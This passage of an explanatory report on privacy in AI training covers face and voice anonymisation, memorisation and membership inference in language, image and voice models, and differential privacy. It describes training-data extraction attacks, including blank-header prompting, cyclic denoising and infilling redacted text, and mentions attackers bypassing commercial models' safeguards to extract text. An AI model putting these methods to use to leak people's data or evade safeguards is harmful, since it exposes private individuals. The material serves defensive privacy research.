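Whichever of these methods is used, it is therefore hard to defend a claim that a large and varied collection of text is anonymous. The shop would do better to redact the emails, still treat them as personal data, and rely on a legal ground for the training. Redaction also helps with minimisation and the balancing test.

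## Removing identity from images and voice recordings

If Odile had phoned the online shop instead of writing, her friends would still recognise her voice in the recording even if the shop deleted every name from the transcript. Her face would identify her in a photograph in the same way. Developers therefore alter the voice or face itself, then measure how often software still recognises the person and how much less useful the altered material is.

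### Altering or discarding a picture

Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of the pixels around it. The optional blur in CommonPool's download script is Gaussian, so nearer pixels count for more. Blurring removes fine detail around the eyes and mouth, but skin tone, hair and the shape of the head may remain. Masking covers the face with a block of solid colour, which removes everything underneath. Replacement uses a generative model to substitute a different face, usually with a similar pose and lighting. A camera can also analyse each picture on the device, pass on only the result and discard the pixels.

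The first three methods depend on a detector to find the face, and they do not alter the rest of the picture. The setting and caption can still identify someone, as they did with the baker's portrait, and so can build, clothing, tattoos and companions. In *Faceless Person Recognition* (2016), Seong Joon Oh and colleagues obscured people's heads in social media photographs and found that a system could still often recognise them using a handful of other tagged pictures of them. It did better when the pictures came from the same event, where each person's clothes stayed the same.

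Cameras also write metadata into the image file, usually in a format called Exif. It can include the time, the camera's serial number and the coordinates where the picture was taken. Editing software may add the photographer's name or a caption. Some files also contain a small preview image, and blurring a face in the main image without updating the preview leaves the original face in the file. Developers can delete all this without harming the picture, though they should first apply the recorded orientation to the image so that it still displays the right way up.

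### How often a recogniser still finds the face

Researchers measure protection by giving a face recognition system pairs of pictures and counting how often it matches an altered face to the right person. *Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* (2025) reports such a test with three recognisers, set to wrongly match one in a thousand pairs of strangers. The recognisers matched between 91.0% and 99.6% of unaltered faces, but only between 0.1% and 1.7% after three existing replacement methods had changed the faces. Chance would produce a rate of 0.1%, so 1.7% is about 17 times the chance rate.

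These recognisers were trained on ordinary faces, but an attacker is not limited to standard products. *HYDRO* (2026) describes attacks that try to reconstruct the original face from the replacement. Reconstructions from a replacement method called RiDDLE did not look much like the original faces, but they contained enough information for a precise match within the dataset. The standard recognisers in the earlier test had matched fewer than 0.7% of RiDDLE's faces. The attack could not reliably recover identities from *HYDRO*'s own replacements, though an independent group should confirm this.

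Some face replacement methods are designed to be reversible, so that an authorised person can restore the original face. A hospital may want this for its own archive. But the images are at best pseudonymised for anyone who can reverse the replacement, and a developer that only needs training data has no reason to keep it reversible.

Attackers can adapt to blurring by blurring their own labelled photographs in the same way and training a recogniser on them, so that it learns what each person looks like when blurred. *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov, 2016) showed that ordinary neural networts trained this way could often pick the right person from a known group, even when people could not. The success rate depends on the strength of the blur, the size of the face and the number of candidates. A solid mask avoids this attack and is just as easy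 to apply.

### The cost for training

Papers on face replacement often measure how good the altered picture looks. *Controllable Localized Face Anonymization Via Diffusion Inpainting* (2025) compares four methods on two collections of portraits. The method that kept the pictures most similar to the originals scored 79 out of 100 for structural similarity, but left 13.8% of people identifiable in one collection and 29.9% in the other. The paper's own method scored 76 and left 1.5% and 4.7% identifiable. It therefore left far fewer people identifiable with only a small loss of similarity, but neither score measures whether a model can learn what it needs from the pictures.

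To measure how much altering pictures affects a model's accuracy, researchers train one model on the originals and another on the altered versions, then compare them on the same task. Kaiyu Yang and colleagues did this with ImageNet in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2022). Obscuring the faces lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, which is unsurprising because most of ImageNet's categories are animals and objects. CommonPool's curators also found similar performance with and without blurring.

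For the clinic in Lyon, replacing each face with a generated one would also replace the skin, and its model needs real skin to learn to recognise skin diseases. The clinic could instead remove the face by cropping each photograph to the affected patch. The developer of a portrait generator cannot remove identity so easily, because a generator trained on blurred faces will learn to draw blurred faces.

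Blurring also does not stop a model from learning about groups of people. Hong and colleagues report that models trained on CommonPool's blurred pictures could still classify people by race and gender much better than chance. The curators suggest that the models either used information outside the face or learned from faces that the blurring had missed. CommonPool also has to include the position of every detected face so that the script can blur it, and anyone who wants to extract the faces can use those positions to find them.

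### Discarding the video on the device

Suppose the baker wants a camera to warn him when someone enters his storeroom at night. Many systems would send the video to a cloud service. *On-Device Generative AI for GDPR-Compliant Visual Monitoring* (Schappacher-Tilp, Kaehling and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to keep the video on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, with an added chip for neural networks. The chip detects people and objects in each frame, and the software then discards the frame. When the scene changes, the software passes a short description of the change to a small language model on the same computer. The model writes an alert, such as "One individual has entered the monitored area," and only this text leaves the device.

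The system processed about 15 frames a second, compared with fewer than one without the chip. It took about 43 seconds to write each alert, which is slow for reporting a break-in. Using a fixed sentence instead would avoid this delay. It would also avoid the risk, which the researchers acknowledge, that the language model adds details nobody observed. The detector recognises only 80 kinds of object, and the system can drop alerts when many things happen at once. The experiment measured speed and memory use, not how often the detector missed someone.

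Sending only an alert protects people better than blurring the video before sending it, because an attacker who intercepts the alert has no face to reconstruct. But the GDPR still applies. The camera captures and analyses people's images, if only for a fraction of a second, and the baker needs a legal ground for that. If only one assistant has a key, even an alert that someone entered at 5:02 is personal data about that assistant. Discarding the pixels also leaves nothing for training an image model, so the method suits monitoring and counting better than building a dataset.

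### What a voice recording reveals

A voice recording can reveal who is speaking and other personal information about them. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lists age, gender, health, personality, ethnic and geographical origin, and social and economic status. If Odile telephoned the shop, the recording would also include her name and a mention of her hip, and it might include the courthouse bell in the background.

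Speaker anonymisation tries to change the voice while keeping the words and, in recent systems, the emotion. A typical system works as follows:

1. A network taken from speech recognition turns the recording into a sequence of features that represent the sounds of the words.
2. A pitch tracker records how the voice rises and falls.
3. Another network computes an embedding of the speaker's voice.
4. The system replaces that embedding with one for a different voice, called a pseudo-speaker. One older system compares the original with a pool of voices, takes the 200 least similar and averages a random 100 of them.
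5. A vocoder, a network that produces sound, combines the words, the pitch and the new voice into a recording.

The three kinds of features overlap, which weakens this approach. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LiveAnon*, tested the word features of their own system by training a simple classifier to identify the speaker from them. The classifier was right 28.8% of the time among 40 speakers, compared with 2.5% for random guessing. Many systems therefore replace each short slice of sound with one of a limited number of codes, which removes some of the voice but often some of the emotion too. Others also change the pitch at random. Rhythm, pauses and the length of particular sounds can still identify a speaker.

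The alternative is to transcribe the recording and have a synthetic voice read the transcript. This removes most of what the speaker's voice conveyed, including how she felt.

### The equal error rate

Researchers usually measure the remaining risk with an attacker that scores how similar two recordings are and decides that the speaker is the same if the score is above a threshold. Suppose it compares ten pairs of recordings from the same speaker and ten pairs from different speakers. With a threshold of 0.5, it misses one of the matching pairs and wrongly matches four of the others. At 0.7, it misses four and wrongly matches one. At 0.6, it misses two and wrongly matches two, so both error rates are 20%, which is called the equal error rate (EER).

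An EER of 0% means the attacker can always tell whether two recordings come from the same person, and 50% means it is guessing, so a higher rate is better for anonymisation. The EER measures errors in comparing pairs of recordings, not the share of people an attacker will fail to identify. If an attacker with an EER of 18% compares one recording with 1,000 known voices, it has an 82% chance of keeping the right person as a possible match and will also keep about 180 others. A second recording could reduce those 180 to about 32 if the errors on the two recordings were independent, which they often are not.

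Two measures are common for how useful a voice recording remains after identity is removed. The word error rate is the share of spoken words that a speech recogniser gets wrong. The emotion score is the average share of recordings that software correctly classifies as neutral, sad, angry or happy. Guessing would score 25%.

### Results from the VoicePrivacy challenges

The VoicePrivacy challenges compare anonymisation systems on the same recordings. The attacker knows the anonymisation method, runs it on its own recordings of each speaker, and trains on the anonymised speech. In 2024, thirteen teams entered 36 systems, and six of the systems reached an equal error rate (EER) of at least 40%.

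*The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues) introduced a stronger attacker. It trains first on about 9,000 hours of speech in which software has changed the speaker's voice, then on the output of the system under test. The organisers later corrected an error in their scoring tools, which lowered the EERs by about 2.5 points on average. In *Listen to the Features*, Schneider, Zabkowski and colleagues (2026) report the corrected scores for the organisers' systems and for their own entry.

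| Recordings | Attacker | EER | Words wrong | Emotion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2024 | 4.6% | 1.9% | 71% |
| Transcribed and read by a synthetic voice | 2024 | 49.5% | 3.8% | 31% |
| Random mix of transcription and voice conversion | 2024 | 41.3% | 3.2% | 47% |
| Blend of several other voices | 2024 | 34.5% | 2.4% | 61% |
| Kim and colleagues' live system | 2024 | 32.3% | 4.3% | 44% |
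| Unaltered | 2026 | 3.4% | 1.8% | 71% |
| Organisers' most private English system | 2026 | 17.1% | 4.5% | 38% |
| Schneider and colleagues' entry | 2026 | 8.9% | 2.6% | 43% |
| Kim and colleagues' live system | 2026 | 18.0% | 4.3% | 44% |

The organisers' system with an EER of 17.1% had scored 34% in 2024. Part of the fall may come from a change in the test, which now also compares men with women, since such pairs can be easier to tell apart. But the EER also clearly depends a great deal on the attacker. Under the rules of the 2024 challenge, Kim and colleagues' system scored 48.8% against an attacker trained only on ordinary speech, and 32.3% against one trained on the system's own output. A vendor's EER is therefore of little use unless the vendor also describes the attacker.

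Contestants had already shown this in *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025). They attacked seven anonymisation systems, including four of the most private entries from 2024, and the best attackers lowered the EERs by 7 to 18 percentage points. The best systems still kept the EER above 25%, which is moderate protection but far below the 50% that guessing would give.

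Schneider and colleagues' entry preserves words very well, but its corrected EER is below 10%, the lowest privacy level the challenge set. Its output also sounds robotic, and automated ratings of sound quality fell from 4.1 to 1.6 out of 5. This hardly matters for training a speech recogniser, but it would matter for a voice assistant that people have to listen to. Kim and colleagues' system can alter a live call with a built-in delay of half a second, which some callers would notice.

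Transcription is not always safe either. One of the organisers' multilingual systems keeps only the transcript and generates new pitch and timing. Its EER was 46% to 47% in French, Spanish and German, but only 22.7% in English. The attacker's training on altered voices used English audiobooks, so the attacker may have been weaker in the other languages. It may also have learned to recognise what people were reading, since the test recordings come from audiobooks. The system got 22% of words wrong on average, compared with 6% for the original recordings, and its emotion score was no better than guessing.

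### What the equal error rate leaves out

The EER is an average, but legal anonymity depends on each person in the dataset. In the 2024 challenge, one system had an EER of 34% for women and 20% for men. An average can hide a few speakers with very distinctive speech whom the attacker recognises every time. *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* (2026) found leaks that the EER had missed in systems from that challenge. The English tests use clean recordings of people reading aloud, while Odile would probably hesitate, interrupt and change the subject.

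Seo, Aulov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond EER*, treat leaks of sex, age and accent as separate from leaks of identity, because an attacker may learn these traits without knowing who is speaking. None of the five systems they tested came first on every measure. One reached an EER of 49.8% when standard recognisers compared its output with original recordings. But those recognisers had not been trained on its output, so the attack was weaker than the one in the VoicePrivacy challenges.

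They also measured whether a system gives each person a consistent new voice, which helps a developer tell speakers apart in a long conversation. But a consistent voice also links a person's recordings, just as the fixed code linked each patient's records in the IQVIA case. A developer that doesn't need to follow speakers across recordings should give each speaker a new voice in every recording, or use one voice for everybody.

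Differential privacy can add a mathematical guarantee of privacy. *DP-VOXLET* (2026) reports results competitive with many entries in the 2024 challenge, none of which offered such a guarantee. But a guarantee about the voice does not cover a name the speaker says aloud.

### Combining text, image and sound

To remove a person's identity from a video, a developer has to remove each identifying detail everywhere it appears. In a video of a baker explaining how he makes bread, his face, voice, words and shop may all identify him. If the developer blurs his face but keeps his voice, his customers will recognise him, and a voice recognition system may too. Even if the developer also changes his voice, the baker may say the name of his shop. The developer then has to remove the name from both the transcript and the soundtrack, and viewers could still read it from his lips, if his mouth is visible,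 or from the sign behind him.

Each part can also help identify the others. The *Face-voice Association across LAnguages and Gender (FLAG) 2027 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2026) describes a contest in which software judges whether a face and a voice belong to the same person. Such software could help an attacker who has a photograph of the baker but no recording of him. Matching a face to a voice is probably much less accurate than matching two photographs, but the attacker only needs it to narrow down the candidates.

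A transcript can also identify a speaker whose voice has been altered. If an attack on Odile's call leaves about 180 candidates, and the transcript shows that the caller is a retired judge who keeps bees in Annecy, only one of them is likely to fit. The EER does not account for what she says. A developer should therefore test the complete files it plans to use, giving the attacker the captions, transcripts and metadata together with the images or recordings. If it has tested only the face and the voice separately, it should treat the altered files as personal data.

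| Method | What it removes | Measured risk that remains | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring the face | Fine facial detail | Adapted recognisers can often pick the person from a known group; no general rate | At most one point of accuracy on ImageNet; high for tasks that need faces |
| Masking the face | All pixels of the detected face | No facial match where the mask covers the face; body, clothing and place can still identify people | Small for most object recognition; total for tasks that need faces |
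| Generating a new face | The original facial features | Standard recognisers match 0.1% to 1.7% in one test and up to 29.9% in another; some faces can be reconstructed | Pictures stay realistic, but skin and other medical detail may be false |
| Deleting metadata | Coordinates, time, device and embedded previews | No general rate; the picture and caption remain | Almost none |
| Discarding pixels on the device | The whole picture | No picture to attack; the time and content of an alert can identify someone | 43 seconds per written alert; no pictures left for training |
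| Changing the voice | Much of the speaker's vocal identity | EER of 9% to 18% for the 2026 English systems above, against 3.4% for unaltered speech | Word errors rise from 1.8% to between 2.6% and 4.5%; emotion score falls from 71% to between 38% and 44% |
| Transcribing and using a synthetic voice | Voice, and pitch and timing if the system generates new ones | EER of 49.5% against the 2024 attacker; 22.7% in English for a similar system in 2026 | Word errors double in both English tests; emotion score falls to 31% or lower |

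## Measuring and limiting what a model retains about people

Redaction tools miss some identifying details, and developers leave names in most of the web text they train on. The harm depends partly on what the trained model can reproduce. Researchers have measured this for text, images and speech, and some of their results appear to conflict.

### Why models memorise some details

A language model learns to predict the next word mostly from patterns that many texts share. For example, "regards" follows "Kind" in millions of emails. No such pattern predicts the last digits of a person's telephone number, so the model can only get them right by retaining them. This helps explain why, according to *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025), models disproportionately memorise unique, rare or oddly formatted text.

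A detail that appears only once in the training data changes the network very little. The network is most likely to retain details that recur in the data but cannot be predicted from a pattern, such as a telephone number in an email signature repeated in every reply.

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of repetition using a public collection of about half a million emails from the American company Enron. Seven openly available models had trained on these emails, so the researchers could check whether an address a model produced was in its training data. They ran 315,000 prompts and counted the real addresses and numbers that the models produced at least once.

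| Occurrences in the training data | Email addresses recovered | Telephone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 2–3 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 4–5 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 6–13 | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| 14–49 (telephone numbers: 14–45) | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| 50 or more (telephone numbers: 46 or more) | 26.9% | 26.3% |

Larger models also memorise more, because they have more parameters (adjustable numbers) in which to store details that help with only a few examples. Four of the seven models differed only in size. Given 5,000 prompts consisting of a blank email header, the model with 70 million parameters produced one real address, while those with 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters produced 6, 88 and 263.

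### Recall and membership inference

To test verbatim recall, researchers give a model the text just before a detail in the training data and check whether it continues with that detail. For Odile's email, the prompt would be "This is Odile Marchetti," and the correct continuation her telephone number. An attacker rarely has the original email, so this test mostly shows what the model has stored.

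In recall by association, the model supplies the detail in response to a new prompt that contains other information about the person, such as "Odile Marchetti's telephone number is". This is a greater threat to her privacy because the attacker needs only her name. Researchers also test whether a model reveals real details when the prompt contains no personal information, such as a request to list some telephone numbers.

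In membership inference, the attacker already has a text or recording and wants to know whether the developer trained on it. Models usually predict their training text slightly better than new text, so the attacker measures the prediction error and, if it is low, guesses that the text was in the training data. A patient would be harmed much more if someone learned that her photograph was in a clinic's lupus dataset than Odile would be if someone learned that her blog was in a web crawl. In an example from the EDPB, a dataset covers the members of a rowing club, so anyone who infers that it includes Alex's data also learns that Alex belongs to the club.

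The usual measure of membership inference is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that an attack gives a higher score to a random training example than to a random example from outside the training data. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Some of the stronger attacks train many comparison models, which *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) calls intractable for large language models. An AUC near 0.5 may therefore mean that the attack was weak rather than that the model retained nothing.

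### Conflicting results for language models

#### Cues in the prompt

*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three multilingual models on email addresses and telephone numbers in 32 languages. All three models had been trained on mC4, a public collection of web text. The researchers prompted them with the 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) that preceded each address or number. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, reproduced 527 email addresses, or 1.08% of those tested, and 118 telephone numbers, or 0.23%.

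The researchers suspected that the model had guessed many of these from the prompt. They therefore measured how much of each detail the prompt already contained:

c(s, p) = LCS(s, p) / |s|

Here *s* is the detail, *p* is the prompt, LCS is the length of the longest unbroken string of characters they share, and |*s*| is the length of the detail. The researchers first standardise the format of both. Suppose a web page gives a fax number as 06 39 98 12 35 and then a telephone number as 06 39 98 12 34. The prompt already contains the telephone number's first nine digits, so the overlap is 0.9. A model could get the number right by copying the fax number and changing the last digit, even if it had never trained on the page.

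The average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses that the largest model reproduced and 0.50 for those it missed. For telephone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. When the researchers counted only prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the hit rate for email addresses fell almost to zero. The model reproduced telephone numbers only when the overlap was high.

Recall by association produced even less. The largest model gave the right email address for 0.06% of prompts, and most of these were Gmail addresses built from the person's name, which anyone could have guessed. When the researchers asked for lists of addresses without naming anyone, it produced 140 real ones, or 0.29%. The models' output included generic addresses beginning with "info@". Eight membership inference attacks had average AUCs between 0.50 and 0.60.

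#### Addresses from blank headers

Makhlouf and colleagues extracted far more from GPT-J-6B, a model with six billion parameters. They gave it 5,000 prompts containing only the labels of an email header, such as "From:", "To:" and "Subject:". On average over three runs, it produced 374 different email addresses from its training data, 7.5% of all the addresses it wrote. The prompts contained no part of anyone's address, so the kind of cues that Luo and colleagues measured cannot explain this result. Prompts taken from real training emails produced only slightly more addresses, 413.

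The two results differ less than they appear to. The 374 addresses are only 0.4% of the 86,689 Enron addresses in the training data. Across all the models and prompts, addresses that occurred 14 times or more made up a fifth of the total but 83% of those recovered. The details from mC4 probably occurred less often, since they came from pages all over the web rather than from colleagues who wrote to each other every day. A blank header also resembles the start of an Enron email, so it steers the model towards that collection, unlike a request for a list.

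Some of the 374 addresses may also be guesses. Many Enron addresses follow the pattern first.last@enron.com, and Makhlouf and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have used this pattern without retaining the particular address. They still count such an address as a leak because it exposes a real person's contact details. But if the model can guess the address from the pattern, removing that person's emails from the training data would not prevent the leak. Telephone numbers are harder to guess, although colleagues' numbers often begin with the same digits. GPT-J-6B produced 76 real numbers from blank headers.

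Luo and colleagues conclude that leakage without cues is negligible, which is fair for a typical address on the web but not for one that the training data repeats dozens of times. A developer that tests only a random sample of details could therefore miss the people most exposed.

#### Fine-tuned models

A hospital that fine-tunes a model usually trains it many times on the same small dataset. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models this way on 26,306 German hospital discharge reports. The models learned to write follow-up care plans, a task that never required them to produce a patient's name. The researchers then simulated an attacker who knows the first letter of a name and the 50 tokens before it.

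Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, raised the number of correct completions from 25 to 91, but these covered 15 different names both before and after. The original model had presumably never trained on the private reports, so its 25 correct completions were probably guesses. Fine-tuning made the model more confident about names, but this test gives little evidence that it exposed more people. For Llama 3.1 8B, correct completions fell from 83 to 48.

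Szep and colleagues also found that the number of times a name occurred explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the small model reproduced it. This seems to contradict the Enron results, but some of the most frequent names were in page headers irrelevant to the task, and the model hardly memorised those names. Training also went through the data at least ten times, so the model trained repeatedly even on names that occurred once.

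#### What carries over to current models

All these models are small or old by the standards of December 2026. GPT-J-6B dates from 2021, and the largest commercial systems have far more parameters, which should make them memorise more. But their developers also change the training data and methods. Google reports that memorisation has fallen from one generation of its Gemma models to the next. Still, *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which attackers bypassed commercial systems' safeguards and extracted training text, including long passages from books.

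Outsiders cannot calculate comparable hit rates for a commercial model without knowing what it was trained on. The percentages above should not be applied to current systems, although the effect of repetition probably still holds.

### Images and voices

#### Extracting pictures

Image generators can reproduce training pictures too. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues took the 350,000 most duplicated examples in the training data of Stable Diffusion and generated 500 images from each one's caption. In these 175 million images, they confirmed reproductions of 94 training pictures. The rate was very low, especially since they had chosen the captions most likely to work.

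*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (Sharma and Martiniani, 2026) describes an attack that extracts memorised pictures without using captions. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. The attack starts with any picture, adds noise until little of the picture is left, lets the model remove the noise, and repeats this with the result. Most pictures keep changing, but some memorised ones return repeatedly. In one run of 10,000 cycles on Stable Diffusion v1.4, a picture of a room with a yellow chair persisted for more than 2,000 cycles. A reverse image search found near-copies on shopping websites, which paste different artworks into the same photograph of a room.

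The method can find memorised pictures that nobody thought to look for. But the attacker must control how much noise the model adds and removes, which users of an ordinary web service usually cannot do. The model dates from 2022, and the pictures described are mainly rooms, stock photographs, logos and watermarks, so the experiment does not show how often a generator would reproduce a private portrait.

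#### Linking names to faces

An image generator can also retain what someone looks like without reproducing a particular photograph. In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had four image generators produce faces for 1,269 public figures and compared the results with real photographs. The likenesses were generally better for more famous people, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.53. Fame is probably a stand-in for how often a person's pictures occur in the training data.

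They also developed a test that needs no photograph of the person. It generates four faces from a name and measures how similar they are to each other and to the faces generated for other names. The four faces should look alike if the model has retained the person's appearance, and differ if it has not. For one generator, SDXL, the test distinguished the better-known half of the names from invented ones with an AUC of 0.95. For the least famous tenth, the AUCs for all four generators were between 0.41 and 0.56, which is close to guessing.

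The baker's name alone is therefore unlikely to produce his face. But these figures describe groups, and he could be an exception if hundreds of websites had copied his portrait. He could run this test without uploading a photograph of himself.

#### Recognising training recordings

Fine-tuned voice cloners reveal much more about their training data. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Whispers*, fine-tuned three of these models on two collections of British and other English speech. Their strongest attack gives the model a recording and its transcript, has it speak the same words, and measures how closely the output matches the recording.

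The attack detected whether a model had trained on any recordings of a given speaker with an AUC ranging from just above 0.80 to nearly 1, and whether it had trained on one particular recording with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.90. To test for a particular recording, the attacker needs that exact recording and must know which public model the company started from. Other recordings of the speaker are enough to test whether the model trained on that person's voice. An actor could therefore use the method to gather evidence that a company had trained on her voice without permission.

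Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models*, found that attacks on models that answer questions about recordings can appear to succeed because of quirks in the dataset. On LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, their attack had an AUC of 0.94 for one model. But a simple classifier that never used the model scored almost 1, because the training and test recordings sounded measurably different. On two datasets without such differences, the attack scored between 0.49 and 0.52, which is about chance.

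They argue that the models nevertheless retain links between a speaker's voice and words. On another dataset, VoxPopuli, the attack scored 0.62 and 0.68 for the two models, but fell to about 0.5 when a synthetic voice replaced the speaker's. This evidence is weak, because a classifier that used only the sound of the recordings scored 0.67 on the same dataset. The synthetic voice may have removed the differences between the training and test recordings. Cai and colleagues guarded against this problem better, because their attack on single recordings also worked when the recordings from outside the training data came from the same speakers as those in it.

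### Removing duplicates, filtering and checking output

Since repetition matters so much, developers should start by removing duplicates. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of image generators, reports that extraction succeeds more often for pictures with more duplicates, and removing duplicates reduces memorisation. The Enron figures suggest how large the effect could be for text. The models revealed 1,191 of the 4,422 email addresses that occurred 50 times or more. At the rate for addresses that occurred once, they would have revealed about seven. This estimate is rough because it assumes repetition explains the whole difference and rests on only three recovered addresses that occurred once.

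Deleting duplicate documents would not achieve such a reduction, because the same signature can appear in hundreds of different emails. A developer also has to count how often each address or telephone number occurs and replace the frequent ones. Software that looks only for exact copies would also keep all the shop pictures, because each shows a different artwork.

Filtering removes personal details before training, but the filters miss some, and removing one person's details can lead the model to reproduce someone else's. Publishing redacted data can also put the removed details at risk. If the online shop trained a model on Odile's original email and then released a redacted version, an attacker could prompt the model to fill in the missing details.

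Diffusion language models are especially suited to filling gaps because they predict masked words from the text on both sides instead of writing from left to right. Luo, Yu and colleagues found that these models revealed much less personal information than ordinary language models when both received only the text before a personal detail. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) warns that such tests can underestimate the risk when an attacker has the redacted document, which also contains the text after the gap. A developer should therefore train on the redacted version too, or keep it private.

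Output checks scan a model's answer for personal details before the user sees it. A developer can add these checks to a finished model and update them quickly, but the model still contains the memorised details, and anyone who downloads it can run it without the checks. For image generators, *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) describes a method that steers new pictures away from memorised ones. Steering too strongly can ruin a picture, so the method includes a second adjustment to preserve quality.

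### Differential privacy

None of these defences guarantees how much a model can reveal. Differential privacy does, by limiting how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let *M* be a training program that makes some random choices. Let *D* be a dataset and *D′* the same dataset without one record. The program is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible finished models,

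Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with *D* and *D′* exchanged. As in the rewriting of text, a smaller ε gives stronger protection. The term δ is a tiny allowance for outcomes that the main bound does not cover. The guarantee also applies to anything people later do with the model, whatever prompts they use, as long as they do not go back to the training data.

#### Training with DP-SGD

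Developers usually train such models with differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Ordinary training calculates a gradient, which is a list of numbers showing how to change each parameter to improve the prediction. DP-SGD changes this procedure as follows:

1. The program selects a random batch, so that each example has only a small chance of being in it.
2. It calculates a separate gradient *g* for each example.
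3. It clips each gradient to a maximum length *C* by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length.
4. It adds the clipped gradients together, then adds random noise to each number in the sum. The noise has a standard deviation of σC, where σ is the noise multiplier.
5. It divides the result by the batch size and updates the model.
6. An accounting program calculates how much privacy all the steps have used up together.

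If *C* is 1, the program leaves a gradient of length 0.5 unchanged and divides one of length 4 by four. Clipping therefore most affects the examples that would have changed the model most, which often contain something unusual. The noise then hides what is left of any one example's influence. Patterns that many examples share survive because their gradients add up. Larger batches also help, because more gradients add up while the program still adds noise only once per batch.

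Each training step reveals a little more about the data, so ε grows during training. Adding up the privacy losses from each step would greatly overstate the total, so modern accounting programs calculate a tighter bound from the noise and the small chance that an example is in any given batch.

#### What an epsilon of 2 means

For ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1, that a developer trained on Odile's email. If we ignore the tiny δ, studying the model can raise these odds to at most 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88%. If the attacker began at 1%, the probability could rise to at most about 7%. Similarly, if a model trained without her email had a one in a million chance of producing her telephone number, training on the email could raise this to at most about 7.4 in a million.

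These are upper limits, and a real attack may do much worse. But they hold only if the email is the protected unit, meaning the record whose removal the guarantee considers, and Odile appears in no other email. If she appears in ten separately protected documents, the limits multiply:

| Documents about one person | Total ε | Maximum change in the odds | Highest probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
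| 1 | 2 | 7.4 times | 88% |
| 2 | 4 | 55 times | 98% |
| 5 | 10 | 22,000 times | 99.995% |
| 10 | 20 | 485 million times | over 99.999999% |

The allowance δ also grows. A δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for one document becomes about 0.8% for ten. The guarantee then gives Odile almost no protection, although the developer can still truthfully advertise an ε of 2.

To give her the same protection, the developer could reduce ε to 0.2 or less per document, which requires more noise or less training, or it could treat everything about one person as a single record and clip it together. A hospital can group records this way because it knows which reports belong to each patient, but a web scraper generally doesn't know which pages describe the same person, and many pages describe several people.

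#### Comparison with the EDPB's test

When a developer applies the EDPB's with-and-without test to model training, differential privacy limits how much the results with and without a person's data can differ. Without this limit, the developer would have to retrain the model without each person's data in turn, several times per person because training is partly random. This is impractical for a large model.

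The two comparisons are the same only if the protected unit is the whole person. The EDPB's test excludes all data relating to the individual, so a guarantee for one document does not meet it when other documents describe that person. The EDPB also asks whether the data would lead to a significantly different belief about someone. An ε of 2 allows a belief to change from 50% to 88%, which would be hard to call insignificant, though it doesn't mean that beliefs will change that much. A developer should therefore also attack the finished model to see how much it reveals in practice.

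### VaultGemma and the cost of private training

In *VaultGemma*, Google's VaultGemma Team (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter language model entirely with DP-SGD and released it for download. The team reported ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 steps with an average batch of about 518,000 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.61.

The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, so the advertised ε does not describe the protection for each person, or even for each document. A long document can be split across several sequences, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, although most sources contributed each document fewer than three times. Because the guarantee counts repeated sequences separately, a résumé that filled one sequence and appeared seven times would have a total ε of 14, which allows the odds to change by a factor of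 1.2 million.

In practice, the model seems to have memorised very little. The VaultGemma Team took about a million samples from the training data, prompted the model with 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation, even when they allowed for small differences, while every Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some. However, the test detects only fairly long passages, so it would miss someone's telephone number if the model gave it in a new sentence.

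The privacy protection reduced quality considerably. The first three rows below come from the VaultGemma Team. The last two come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026), in which the models wrote encyclopedia articles and software checked the claims.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2, 1.5B (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
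| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Correct claims in articles about AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Correct claims in articles about science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

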